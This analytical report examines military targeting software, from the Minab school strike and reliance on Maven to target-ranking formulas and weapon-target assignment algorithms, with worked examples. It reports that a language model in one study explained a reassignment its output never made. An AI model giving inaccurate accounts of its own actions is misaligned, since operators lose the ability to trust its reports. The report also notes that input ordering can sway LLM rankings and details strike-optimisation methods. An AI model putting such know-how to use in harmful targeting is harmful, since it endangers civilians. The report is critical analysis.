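Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and that it later became a recommended target for the first day. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Some staff at Central Command expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials concluded that these staff had relied too heavily on its AI.

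Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users of such tools often come to expect something different from what the contract says.

Much remains unestablished:

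- No public account shows whether an algorithm ranked the site as a first-day target or staff selected it while using Maven.
- There is no public evidence that a language model handled the record. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but other accounts of Maven deny that language models select targets. Anthropic's chief executive has said he doesn't know whether or how the military used its software to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA.
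- Nobody has reported whether Maven's asset recommender proposed the Tomahawks.
- It is unclear why staff expected Maven to flag old data, or whether it had any function at the time that could have done so.
- Nobody can say whether slower planning by hand would have caught the error, which several earlier reviews had missed.

In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited unnamed sources who blamed people for the strike. That report and the later account can both be true, because people failed to correct the record and others may have trusted the software to notice. The evidence that the record was out of date is stronger than the evidence for this trust, which comes from anonymous officials describing an unpublished inquiry.

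### The official inquiry

Within days of the strike, US military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible, according to Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Central Command then opened a formal investigation under a general from outside the command, Fox News reported in March 2026 in *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. A separate review of the intelligence fell behind schedule, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

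By September officials were saying that the main investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In October Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. There was no final decision on timing, and the Pentagon's official position was that the investigation was continuing.

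Congress has tried to force the report's release through the annual defence bill. *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (Stassis, 2026) describes a Senate provision that would restrict Hegseth's travel funds until the department releases certain information. The House version would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. Those 30 days can't start while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is unfinished.

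Negotiators had still not settled the bill when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) appeared on 17 November. Five days later, the government had not yet explained what caused the strike, according to *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a summary of The Atlantic's reporting by the Russian regional site 72news.ru.

### Why allocation software inherits these errors

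Because allocation software treats every entry on the target list as a valid target, an outdated record can rise to the top of the plan. Suppose an engine scores the three invented targets by multiplying each one's value by the chance that an attack succeeds:

| Target | Value | Chance of success | Score | Record last checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.8 | 40 | 2 weeks ago |
| B | 60 | 0.9 | 54 | 9 years ago |
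| C | 30 | 0.9 | 27 | 1 month ago |

The engine ranks B first, and would do so even if B had become a school eight years ago, because the date of the last check does not affect the score.

A designer could make the score account for the chance that each target's record is still correct. If that chance is 0.7 for B and close to 1 for the others, B's score falls to about 38 and it drops to second place. But if the force can attack two targets that day, the engine still assigns aircraft to B. Lowering the score is appropriate when a target may turn out to be less useful than planners hoped. If the possible mistake is bombing a school, the engine also needs a rule that keeps B out of the plan until someone has checked it.

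Supporters of decision-support software reply that a single shared database can catch such errors as well as spread them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect it to eliminate conflicting copies, because everyone would work from one source that the software continuously cross-checks. In such a system, the 2019 remarks about Minab could have appeared beside the site's classification and coordinates. Some targeting experts also want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. That check could have caught the error at Minab, because public maps already labelled the school.

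Palantir has since added a tool that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags anything that might disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tool has caught some anomalies. There are no public figures for how many anomalies it has caught or missed, or how often it has raised a false alarm.

An error in a shared database also reaches every user at once, and cross-checking can't reveal a change that nobody has recorded. The CSET paper warns that officers may check less themselves if they believe the system "already cross-checks everything". Some of Central Command's staff reportedly believed something similar about Maven before the Minab strike. To guard against this, the software could show which checks it ran on each entry and when, and block any target with a warning until a named person has resolved it.

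## Ranking targets against the commander's priorities

Even a correct target list still has to be ranked by the commander's written priorities. The simplest way for software to do this is a weighted sum. Staff score each target on how far an attack would advance each of the commander's objectives, and each objective has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts. The software multiplies each score by the objective's weight, adds the results to get the target's value, and lists the targets from highest value to lowest.

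Public US doctrine describes no such formula. Staffs arrive at an order through meetings and judgement, guided by the day's air operations directive.

### How staffs rank targets by hand

Under Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, forces can nominate a target for the day's list only after it has been validated. A board or similar body checks that the target serves the commander's guidance and that attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

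According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, the air operations centre's targeting team merges the nominations, ranks them by their potential to achieve the desired effects and tries to meet the other forces' priorities and deadlines. The publication gives no scale for measuring that potential, so two officers working from the same directive could rank the same targets differently and both be following doctrine.

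The overall commander may also set up a joint targeting coordination board, where the forces present their competing priorities. The board reviews the last 24 hours of the campaign, the commander's guidance for the next 72 hours, each force's main operations for the next 48 and the targeting priorities for the next 24. It therefore deals much more with broad priorities than with individual targets. The U.S. Air Force would prefer that the air component commander approve the target list, which could make the board unnecessary. This would save time, but the air component commander would be approving their own staff's ranking of the other forces' nominations. To address this, the Air Force says the work should be done in full view of all the forces.

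Military manuals differ on how firm the cut line is. The U.S. Army's older manual *FM 6-20-10* treats it as the division between targets the force will attack and those it won't. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call it an estimate of the available resources. In their version, a target above the line isn't guaranteed to be attacked, and one below it may still be. When planners can't fit in a nominated target, the commander who wanted it attacked can look for other means, change the desired effect, or accept that the objective won't be met in this cycle.

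NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, says that the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not release the new text. The 2018 edition is therefore the newest that the public can read, and some of it may have changed. The revised doctrine still makes commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing", whatever automated tool they use.

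### What software can take over

Software can merge the nominations, remove duplicates, calculate values, sort the list and redraw the cut line when the number of available aircraft changes. If the commander changes a weight, it can re-sort hundreds of targets at once. But it needs scores and weights to start with, and doctrine provides neither in a form software can use directly.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff list characteristics for analysts to study when scoring a target. For a factory, these include its current and maximum output, the stocks that could cover a loss, and how quickly repairs would restore production. Someone has to convert these measurements, in units such as tonnes and days, into a single score such as 4 or 2.

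The weights are harder to set because the air operations directive gives each objective only an approximate "weight of effort". The U.S. Air Force advises against specific figures, because planners can't measure the effects of air power precisely and need room to adapt. A weighted sum requires exact numbers, so someone must replace the commander's deliberately approximate weights with specific figures.

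Copying the weights of effort into the formula would also be a mistake, because they describe each objective's share of the flying, not its importance. An objective may need 60 per cent of the flying because its targets are numerous or well defended, even if another objective is more important.

### How weights change the order

Suppose the commander has two objectives, keeping enemy aircraft on the ground and slowing the enemy's resupply. Staff score the three invented targets from 0 to 5 against each objective.

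| Target | Score: enemy aircraft | Score: enemy resupply | Value with weights 2 and 1 | Value with weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

With weights of 2 and 1, target A scores 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10 and ranks first. Swapping the weights puts B first, even though nothing about the targets has changed. The weights therefore determine which target is attacked if the force can attack only one that day. If it can attack two, A and B are both assigned aircraft with either set of weights, and C has to wait.

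C ranks third under any positive weights because it scores no higher than A or B on either objective. The order of A and B depends only on which objective has the larger weight, so the commander needs to decide whether grounding aircraft or slowing resupply matters more, but not by how much. A good engine would show this to its users so that they don't spend time arguing over an exact ratio that doesn't affect the ranking.

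Sometimes the exact ratio does matter. Suppose new intelligence raises B's scores to 3 and 5. With weights of 2 and 1, B now leads A by 11 to 10. With weights of 4 and 1, A leads by 18 to 17. Both pairs of weights are consistent with a directive that puts enemy aircraft first, so the person who enters the ratio determines which target ranks higher.

### Strict priority

Strict priority does not use the ratio. The engine ranks targets on the first objective alone and uses the second only to break ties. Target A, which scores 4 for enemy aircraft, stays ahead of the rescored B, which scores 3, however much striking B would slow resupply.

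This rule still makes an extreme trade-off between the objectives. With two objectives and whole-number scores from 0 to 5, it gives the same order as a weighted sum in which the first weight is more than five times the second, so one extra point on the first objective outweighs any possible gain on the second. That suits a commander who would give up everything else for the first objective, but few commanders mean their written priorities that literally.

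Strict priority can also govern how the engine assigns aircraft to the ranked targets, so that no lower target displaces a higher one. Suppose the force has two pairs of aircraft, A needs both, and B and C need one pair each. With the original values of 10, 8 and 5, strict priority sends both pairs to A. An engine that maximises total value attacks B and C instead, because together they are worth 13. That choice is right only if the commander would accept two lesser targets in place of the most important one. The commander probably wouldn't accept this trade if enemy aircraft from A were about to bomb the force's own base.

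US doctrine uses both approaches. The U.S. Air Force applies strict priority to ordinary targets that turn up while missions are being flown, so attacking them may not take resources from higher-priority targets. For planned attacks, the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that timing, supporting aircraft and other limits may lead the force to depart from the list's order, and they want targeting staff to assess how each change affects the whole effort. An engine therefore needs to apply the correct rule to each target.

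### Ranking by a language model

A language model could rank targets without explicit scores or weights. Staff would give it the target list and the commander's guidance in ordinary prose, and it would return a ranked list. In March 2026 an anonymous Defense Department official told MIT Technology Review that the military might use generative AI in this way, and that the model could take into account where aircraft are. People would then check its recommendations.

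The official was describing a possible use, but some retellings present it as an established one. Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* states that such systems "are being used" in the campaign against Iran. ScatterAI's headline, *Pentagon Confirms AI Chatbots Will Rank Kill Lists* (2026), describes the possibility as a confirmed plan.

Klare gives no source for his statement that commanders can rank targets this way with Maven and Claude. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) is better sourced, but it doesn't establish whether they have done so. It cites several people familiar with US operations who said that tools such as Claude had flagged potential targets in Iran. Flagging a target puts it forward for consideration but doesn't rank it against others.

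Researchers have tested how stable language-model rankings are, using films, books and search results. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, had three small open models rank items for a user, with each list shuffled into 20 different orders. They took the rankings from the models' internal probabilities, so the same input always gave the same ranking and only the shuffling could change it.

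They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two rankings put pairs of items in the same order. The same researchers had used it in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025). A tau of 1 means that the rankings agree on every pair, and 0 means that they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. For lists of 25 items, the models' average tau was between 0.58 and 0.70 when they were simply asked to rank. A list of 25 items has 300 pairs, so two rankings of the same list disagreed on about 45 to 63 pairs on average.

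A weighted sum has no such problem, because A is worth 10 whether it is in the first row or the last.

*Ranked by Position* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers moved one unchanged item through every place on the input list. The average rank of irrelevant items varied by up to 3.09 places, compared with 0.06 for a model built to ignore input order. Near the cut line, three places could decide whether the force attacks a target. The effect was also regular enough that a force competing for aircraft could improve its chances by placing its nominations in the right part of the input list.

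Correcting for this is difficult because the favoured places differ between models:

- In *Ranked by Position*, items did best a little way down from the top of the input list.
- In one of the tests by Bito and colleagues, later places had the advantage over early ones.
- The search ranker in *ResRank* (2026) worked best with the most relevant results first, and its average quality score fell by more than 6 points when the researchers reversed the order.
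- *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) also reports worse results when relevant passages weren't at the start, although extra training reduced the effect.

*ResRank* reassures readers that search engines already return results in rough order of relevance. This is little help with a target list, which is in order of importance only if someone has already ranked it.

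Bito and colleagues raised tau to between 0.72 and 0.80 by combining three shuffled runs. Another method, which picks the top item, removes it, shuffles the rest and repeats, reached 0.76 to 0.83 but needed 25 runs for 25 items. A third method was the best at getting relevant items into the top five, but its tau stayed below 0.13. A method can therefore do well on a common test of accuracy even though its full ranking depends almost entirely on the order of the input.

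These findings come from models that were choosing films, not targets, and were much smaller than the ones companies now supply to the Pentagon. Larger models may be more consistent. There is also less evidence about wording than about order. Bito and colleagues used one prompt template throughout, though they cite earlier research showing that a prompt's formatting can change a model's output. A headquarters could test the effects of both order and wording on its own lists by shuffling the targets, rephrasing the guidance without changing its meaning, and counting how many targets cross the cut line.

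In a safer design, the language model would read the intelligence reports and suggest scores, each with its supporting passage, and a formula would rank the targets. The suggested scores could still vary from run to run, but an officer could check a doubtful score, such as a 4 for target A, without reconsidering the whole list.

### Where a ranking goes wrong

A weighted sum counts an objective twice if it appears under two names. Suppose someone adds a third objective, "disrupt enemy logistics", with a weight of 1. This is almost the same as slowing resupply, so each target gets the same score for both. A and B now tie at 12, although the commander never asked for more emphasis on supplies.

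Official lists of factors can also lead to double counting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff measure a factory's capacity by its current and maximum output. They also assess its "cushion", or ability to absorb damage and keep working, which depends partly on idle capacity, the gap between current and maximum output. They don't tell analysts to add these factors together, but a scoring sheet that did so would count that gap twice.

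The totals can also look more precise than they are. A leads B by 10 to 8 with the original scores, but they tie at 10 if an analyst gives B a 3 instead of a 2 for enemy aircraft. The software could test the ranking by changing each score by one point, one at a time. This would show that A and B are too close to separate with confidence, but that no single one-point change lifts C out of third place.

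Priorities also go out of date. In the standard cycle, they are two and a half days old when the first aircraft fly and three and a half days old when the flying day ends. Software can re-sort the list in seconds, but only if someone updates the weights. The U.S. Air Force warns that staff absorbed in the daily routine can slip into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy". A faster engine could make it easier to slip into this, because it produces a new list every day even if nobody has reconsidered what the list is for.

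A target's value also changes after an attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have analysts estimate how much of its value a target regains each day through repairs, to judge when another attack is worthwhile. An engine that doesn't receive damage reports will leave a wrecked site near the top of the list.

Adding up separate values fails when targets depend on one another. Suppose A and C are fuel depots that serve the same airfield, and either can keep it running. Destroying both is worth 15, but destroying only one is worth nothing. If the force can attack two targets, the engine picks A and B because their separate values total 18, but it gains only B's 8 points. Attacking A and C would have gained 15. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn commanders that removing one seemingly isolated target from a list can make the entire list ineffective.

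A designer can tell the software to score A and C as a pair. But 300 targets form 44,850 possible pairs, and someone who understands the enemy's fuel, power and communications has to identify the ones that matter. The order of attacks also links targets. Aircraft may have to attack an air-defence site first to reach other targets, even if the site has little value of its own. The U.S. Air Force therefore distinguishes sequence from priority, but notes that a target sometimes deserves a higher priority because of what attacking it makes possible.

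No score can replace the legal judgement of whether an attack is proportionate, meaning that the expected civilian harm would not be excessive compared with the military advantage. If the score subtracts points for expected civilian deaths, a high enough military value can offset any number of deaths and keep a target at the top of the list. Ranking also only compares targets with one another, while the law applies to each attack separately, so the force may be forbidden to attack even the highest-ranked target.

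The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding on strikes that endanger civilians "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm exceeds set limits, the decision goes to the defense secretary or the president. Experts cited by Lyngaas say militaries should never leave the judgement of how much civilian harm is acceptable to technology. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff are more willing to use numbers in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College paper. Their design uses software to estimate the likelihood of collateral damage and takes the commander's risk tolerance as an input, but a person makes the final decision to engage.

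### The case for explicit weights

People make most of these mistakes too. Staff who rank targets by discussion can count one argument twice, follow last week's priorities or overlook a link between two depots. The main advantage of a scoring formula is that others can inspect its weights. A commander who sees that target A ranks first only if enemy aircraft matter more than resupply can confirm that priority or change it. After a bad strike, investigators can rerun the ranking with that day's scores and weights to see why the target came first.

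A staff discussion leaves less to examine. Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine requires planners to explain to the commander why they selected their targets, but they can give a sound reason for every target without saying how much progress on one objective they gave up for progress on another.

This defence works only if the people responsible can see the weights and know where the scores came from. If target A gets a 4 with no explanation, the judgement behind it is as hidden as it would be in a staff discussion. For anyone to challenge the score, the software has to record who gave it, when and on what evidence.

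The defence is much weaker for a language model that ranks the list directly. It can write reasons for its order, but it has no stated weights that a commander could change to see the effect. If someone shuffles the list and asks again, the model may produce a different order with equally plausible reasons.

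## Matching aircraft and weapons to targets

Once each target has a value, the engine assigns strike assets to the targets. The core of this step is the weapon-target assignment problem, which is to distribute weapons over targets to minimize the total target value expected to survive. A "weapon" here can be a single missile or an aircraft with its whole load.

### The formula

In its textbook form, the task is to choose the assignments that make this total as small as possible:

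Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^(xᵢⱼ)

- i stands for a weapon and j for a target.
- Vⱼ is the value of target j, which comes from the ranking.
- pᵢⱼ is the chance that weapon i achieves the wanted effect on target j.
- xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i goes to target j and 0 if it doesn't. Each weapon can go to one target at most.
- Πᵢ means multiplying over all the weapons, and Σⱼ means adding over all the targets.

The term 1 − pᵢⱼ is the chance that the weapon fails. The exponent is 1 if the weapon is sent to the target and 0 if it isn't, so weapons that aren't sent contribute a factor of 1 and don't change the product. For each target, the product is the chance that every weapon sent there fails. Multiplying that chance by the target's value gives its expected surviving value.

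Each pᵢⱼ combines the chances of every step that has to succeed. Suppose an aircraft has a 0.95 chance of being fit to fly and a 0.9 chance of getting through the air defences. Its weapon has a 0.95 chance of working, a 0.9 chance of hitting and a 0.96 chance of achieving the effect if it hits. Multiplying these invented figures gives a pᵢⱼ of about 0.7.

A second weapon on the same target adds less than it would alone because it only matters if the first one fails. If target A is worth 10 points and weapon 1 has a 0.8 chance of destroying it, weapon 1 destroys an expected 8 points and leaves 2. Weapon 2, with a 0.7 chance, would destroy an expected 7 points alone, but after weapon 1 it adds only 0.7 of the remaining 2 points, or 1.4.

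The formula doesn't reward saving weapons, since any weapon with some chance of success lowers the total a little. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) and *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) both add a penalty for each weapon used. If the penalty is 1.5 points, a second weapon that lowers the total by 1.4 isn't worth sending. Someone then has to decide how many points of target value a weapon is worth.

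### Two weapons and two targets

Suppose A is worth 10 and B is worth 8, as in the ranking example, and the force has two weapons:

| | Chance against A | Chance against B |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Weapon 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

A simple approach, called a greedy method, repeatedly makes the most valuable assignment available until the weapons run out. It first assigns weapon 1 to A, which destroys an expected 8 points, compared with 5.6 against B. Weapon 2 would then add 1.4 points against A or 0.8 against B, so it also goes to A, bringing the expected total to 9.4 points destroyed.

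There are four ways to use both weapons:

| Plan | Expected value destroyed | Expected value surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Both to A | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| 1 to A, 2 to B | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| 1 to B, 2 to A | 12.6 | 5.4 |
| Both to B | 5.8 | 12.2 |

The best plan destroys 12.6 points, about a third more than the greedy one. Both weapons work well against A, but only weapon 1 works well against B. The greedy method assigns weapon 1 to A because that looks best at the first step, and it never revises that choice.

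The commander may still not want the plan with the highest expected value. In that plan, A has a 30 per cent chance of surviving. If the commander will accept no more than 10 per cent, both weapons must go to A, which cuts its chance of surviving to 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent. Norkin adds such a requirement for targets that the force must destroy with near certainty. Here it lowers the expected value by 3.2 points, and the engine should show the commander that reduction.

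### Why larger problems are hard

A computer can check every possible plan for two weapons, but not for many more. There are 10²⁰ ways to send 20 weapons to 10 targets, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 3,000 years.

Both Norkin and Mammadov and colleagues trace the problem to A. S. Manne's *A Target-Assignment Problem* (1958). Den Broeder, Ellison and Emerling published the greedy method a year later. In 1986 Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't rule out methods that solve most practical problems quickly.

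The problem is easy in two special cases. If all the weapons are identical, the greedy method always finds the best plan. Suppose three weapons each have a chance of 0.5 against either target. Successive weapons add 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points at A, and 4, 2 and 1 at B. Because the gains at each target only shrink, the method can take the three largest, 5, 4 and 2.5. In the other easy case, each target gets exactly one weapon, so the products disappear from the formula, and a standard procedure from the 1950s, the Hungarian method, finds the best pairing quickly. The problem is hard when the weapons differ and several can be sent to one target.

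### Exact solvers and faster approximations

For decades, people had quick methods but couldn't tell how far the answers fell short of the best plan. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2007) addressed this with branch and bound, which sorts the possible plans into groups and discards whole groups at a time. In the two-weapon example, suppose the solver has found the plan that leaves 5.4 points surviving. It then considers all plans that send weapon 1 to A, which leave only weapon 2 for B, so at least 7.2 points of B will survive. That is worse than 5.4, so the solver can discard the whole group without working out the plans in it.

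Several newer methods use logarithms to turn the multiplication into addition. Each weapon gets a fixed score against each target, and the software adds the scores of the weapons assigned to that target. Against A, weapon 1 scores 1.61 and weapon 2 scores 1.20. The total, 2.81, corresponds to a survival chance of 0.06, the same as 0.2 × 0.3. Converting scores back into chances still involves a curve, so the software approximates it with a series of connected straight lines, which allows standard programs for linear problems to find a plan.

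Andersen, Pavlikov and Toffolo (2022) compared linear versions of the weapon-target assignment problem. One uses straight-line approximations and is fairly easy to solve even for large problems. An exact version needs so many extra variables that many large problems become unmanageable. Their branch-and-adjust method starts from the approximation and still reaches the exact answer.

Norkin uses the approximate version and solves a problem with 14 targets in under a fifth of a second on a laptop. His lines touch the curve only at whole-number scores. Between the first two points, they can understate a target's chance of survival by up to about 8 percentage points, so the plan isn't guaranteed to be the best. More lines would make the approximation more accurate but also enlarge the problem.

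Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large‐Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch‐Price‐And‐Cut*, developed an exact solver for very large problems. Methods of this type start with a small selection of the possible weapon combinations and add others only if they could improve the plan. Exact methods are impractical in the worst cases, but the 2025 solver suggests that Mammadov and colleagues are too pessimistic in calling them impractical for large real-world problems in general.

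Their own method improves on the greedy one by letting weapons change targets. Each platform, such as a ship or aircraft, calculates how much each possible change of target for one of its weapons would help. The platforms share these results, make the best changes that don't affect one another, and repeat the process. In the two-weapon example, the first round assigns weapon 1 to A and weapon 2 to B, for a total of 8.8 points. The second round moves weapon 2 to A, which raises the total to 9.4, and the third moves weapon 1 to B, which raises it to 12.6.

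This success depends on the numbers. If weapon 2's chance against B is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the first round produces a plan worth 9.6. Moving either weapon alone makes that plan worse, so the method stops there, even though moving both at once would still give the 12.6 plan.

The published tests cover these sizes:

| Source | Method | Largest problem | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and colleagues | Branch and bound | 80 weapons, 80 targets | Best plan |
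| Ahuja and colleagues | Repeated improvement of a first plan | 200 weapons, 200 targets | Almost the best plan, in a few seconds |
| Norkin | Straight-line approximation | 65 weapons, 14 targets | Approximate plan in 0.185 seconds |
| Mammadov and colleagues | Changes to one weapon at a time | 9 weapons, 5 targets | Close to the best plan after one or two rounds |
| Mammadov and colleagues | The same | 150 weapons, 30 targets | Better than two rival methods; no comparison with the best plan |

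One of the two competing methods in the last row was at a disadvantage because it could assign only one weapon to each target. The close match on small problems is a median over 100 random cases, so it could hide some plans that got stuck.

The 2007 result covered 200 weapons and 200 targets, which is on the scale of a daily air plan, so matching weapons to targets has probably not been the main constraint for a long time. This supports CSET's view that data about a military's own forces is the bigger obstacle.

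### Ruling out impossible pairs

Many pairs of weapons and targets can be ruled out before the solver runs, for example because the aircraft cannot carry the right weapon or the target is out of range. *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (Naeem, Masood and colleagues, 2009) describes such a filter for air defence. The software lists the types of weapon that can defeat the threat, keeps those that the defenders have, and then keeps those that will have the threat in range. It then scores only the remaining pairs.

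Mammadov and colleagues instead give an out-of-range pair a success chance of zero. This works in their model because each weapon has a cost, so using one for no gain makes the plan worse. Without that cost, assigning a spare weapon to an out-of-range target would not change the total, and the solver might do it.

Filtering makes the problem smaller, but a mistake in the filter is hard to notice. If an outdated record wrongly lists weapon 1 as unusable against B, the best remaining plan sends both weapons to A. The software would correctly report 9.4 as the highest total among the remaining plans, and the planner would never see the 12.6 plan. A good engine would therefore let planners see which pairs it removed and why.

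Some weapon-target assignments are possible separately but not together. Shin, Lee and Choi (2019), in *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, modelled two launchers whose interceptors could collide or home in on one another. They simulated the flight paths and listed every clashing pair of shots in a table, then barred the solver from choosing both shots in a pair. With six incoming missiles, this ruled out about half of the combinations.

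Adding the table raised the solver's time from 0.1 seconds to 3 hours for 6 missiles, and from 2.4 seconds to more than 8 hours for 12. The solver found its solutions within 100 seconds for 6 missiles and 15 minutes for 12, and spent the rest of the time trying to confirm that they were the best. A planning staff could stop early and accept a plan that hasn't been proven the best. Air planning has many similar conflicts, such as two formations that need the same tanker, so solving times for the plain formula are a poor guide to those for a full air plan.

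### Attacking in stages

The formula assumes that planners commit every weapon at once. In the dynamic version of the problem, they send some weapons, look at the result and then decide what to do with the rest.

With the original numbers, planners could first send weapon 2 to A. If it succeeds, they send weapon 1 to B. If it fails, they send weapon 1 to A, where it is now worth 8 points, compared with 5.6 at B. The expected total is 0.7 × (10 + 5.6) + 0.3 × 8, or about 13.3, compared with 12.6 for the best plan that assigns both weapons at once. The order matters, because starting with weapon 1 against A gives only about 10.

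Attacking in stages can also save weapons. Norkin points out that firing one at a time until something hits gives the same chance of success as firing them all together. With three weapons that each have a 0.5 chance of hitting, firing one at a time uses an average of 1.75 weapons instead of three.

These gains depend on a quick and accurate damage report. If the report wrongly lists A as destroyed, weapon 1 goes to B and A survives. Waiting for the report also gives the enemy time to move or make repairs. The calculation is harder too, because attacks on 10 targets have 1,024 possible outcomes and the best first step depends on what planners would do after each one.

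### Learned methods and language models

Software can learn to estimate the chance that a strike will succeed or to assign aircraft and weapons to targets. *Artificial Intelligence for Command and Control of Air Power* (Voke, 2019), a student paper by a US Air Force major, proposes a neural network that would use data on the target and its surroundings to estimate the chance of success for each combination of weapon and fuse. Rules would then turn these estimates into a recommendation. Without these rules, Voke notes, the model could recommend a nuclear weapon against every target, because that has the highest chance of success.

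*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025) describes reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, as a promising way to make the assignments. But it needs a lot of training data and its choices are hard to interpret, which limits its use where mistakes are dangerous. Autenrieb and Ostermann tested a language model instead.

The simulation had ten interceptors, ten incoming targets and three places to defend. At regular intervals, the software sent GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the distances, closing speeds, threat levels, priorities and previous assignment. The model had to return a list of one target number per interceptor. The software checked the format, repeated the request if the answer was malformed, and switched to a conventional solver after repeated errors. Each answer took one to two seconds. In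 the one scenario reported, the interceptors stopped all ten targets within 290 simulated seconds.

This is weak evidence that a language model can do the matching:

- The procedure takes its first assignment from the Hungarian method or at random, and the prompt told the model to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better. Autenrieb and Ostermann report that the assignments stayed consistent throughout, so the model may have done little more than repeat a conventional solver's answer.
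- They say that conventional methods performed similarly but give no figures.
- The test left out the hard part of the problem. It had equal numbers of interceptors and targets and no success chances, and the Hungarian method solves the standard version of that task exactly.
- In a sample answer printed in the paper, the model's explanation says that it reassigned two interceptors. Its list is identical to the previous one.

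The format check can also send an interceptor after a target the model didn't select. If the model returns a target number outside the allowed range, the software changes it to the nearest allowed number, so target 14 becomes target 10 if 10 is the highest number allowed. For ground strikes, the software should reject such an answer.

Newer language models may do better, but a conventional solver handles the plain formula faster, and someone can check its answer against the stated values and probabilities. A language model seems more useful for supporting the solver, such as by turning a commander's written instruction into a limit that a planner then confirms.

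### What carries over from missile defence

Much of this research is about stopping incoming missiles and aircraft, but the same formula applies to strikes. Diminishing returns and the weakness of the greedy method carry over too.

Defense and strike planning can have different aims. Naeem and colleagues distinguish between saving as much as possible of what the defenders are protecting and destroying as much as possible of the attacking force. Strike planning corresponds to the second. Defenders may have only seconds to decide, while planners of deliberate attacks have hours and can wait for a better plan or compare several.

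Unlike an interceptor, which flies once, an aircraft can also be reused, and it can attack two targets on one flight if they are close together. An engine can treat the aircraft's two bombs as separate weapons, but it then needs extra rules to ensure the aircraft can reach both targets in time. The biggest difference is that buildings often have civilians in or near them, and the textbook formula has no term for civilians.

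### When the success chances are wrong

Voke lists the data needed to estimate a strike's chance of success, including the weapon's reliability and accuracy, the target's size and protection, the local air defences, visibility and whether satellite navigation works. Some of these figures come from simulations. Voke gives the example of a warhead that penetrates a hardened structure in simulations but not in practice. He proposes using damage reports to correct the estimates, though this helps only after the force has relied on the wrong figure at least once.

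A wrong estimate doesn't always change the best plan. In the two-weapon example, weapon 2's chance of destroying A could fall from 0.7 to 0.32 before another plan became better. At 0.4, the same plan would still be best, but it would destroy an expected 9.6 points instead of the predicted 12.6. The engine can calculate how wrong each estimate can be before the best plan changes, and show planners which estimates to check.

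Errors also tend to make the chosen plan look better than it is. If analysts overestimate some chances and underestimate others, a solver that maximises the total will favour the overestimated ones. The more pairs it can choose from, the more likely it is to pick some that look good only because of an error.

The formula holds only if each weapon succeeds or fails independently. Suppose weapon 1 fails against A only when the enemy jams satellite navigation, which happens 20 per cent of the time, and jamming defeats weapon 2 as well. The weapons' individual chances of success are still 0.8 and 0.7, but sending both to A now destroys 8 points instead of 9.4. That is the same as sending weapon 1 alone, because weapon 2 fails whenever weapon 1 does.

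Sending the weapons to different targets doesn't remove the problem. If the same jamming affects both attacks in the 12.6 plan, the expected total stays the same, but the chance that both attacks fail rises from 9 per cent to about 21 per cent. A solver that uses only the expected total rates the two situations as equal.

Wrong target data links misses in the same way, because all the weapons sent to the same wrong coordinates will miss. If the coordinates are right but the building is a school, as at Minab, a second weapon makes the outcome worse.

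### Civilian harm as a limit or a cost

Mammadov and colleagues write that advanced assignment algorithms "minimize collateral damage", but their own algorithm minimises only the total of surviving target value and weapon cost. An engine accounts for civilian harm only if someone adds it to the problem, either as a limit that no plan may break or as a penalty that counts against a plan. Norkin treats spending on weapons in both ways, and the same mathematics applies to harm.

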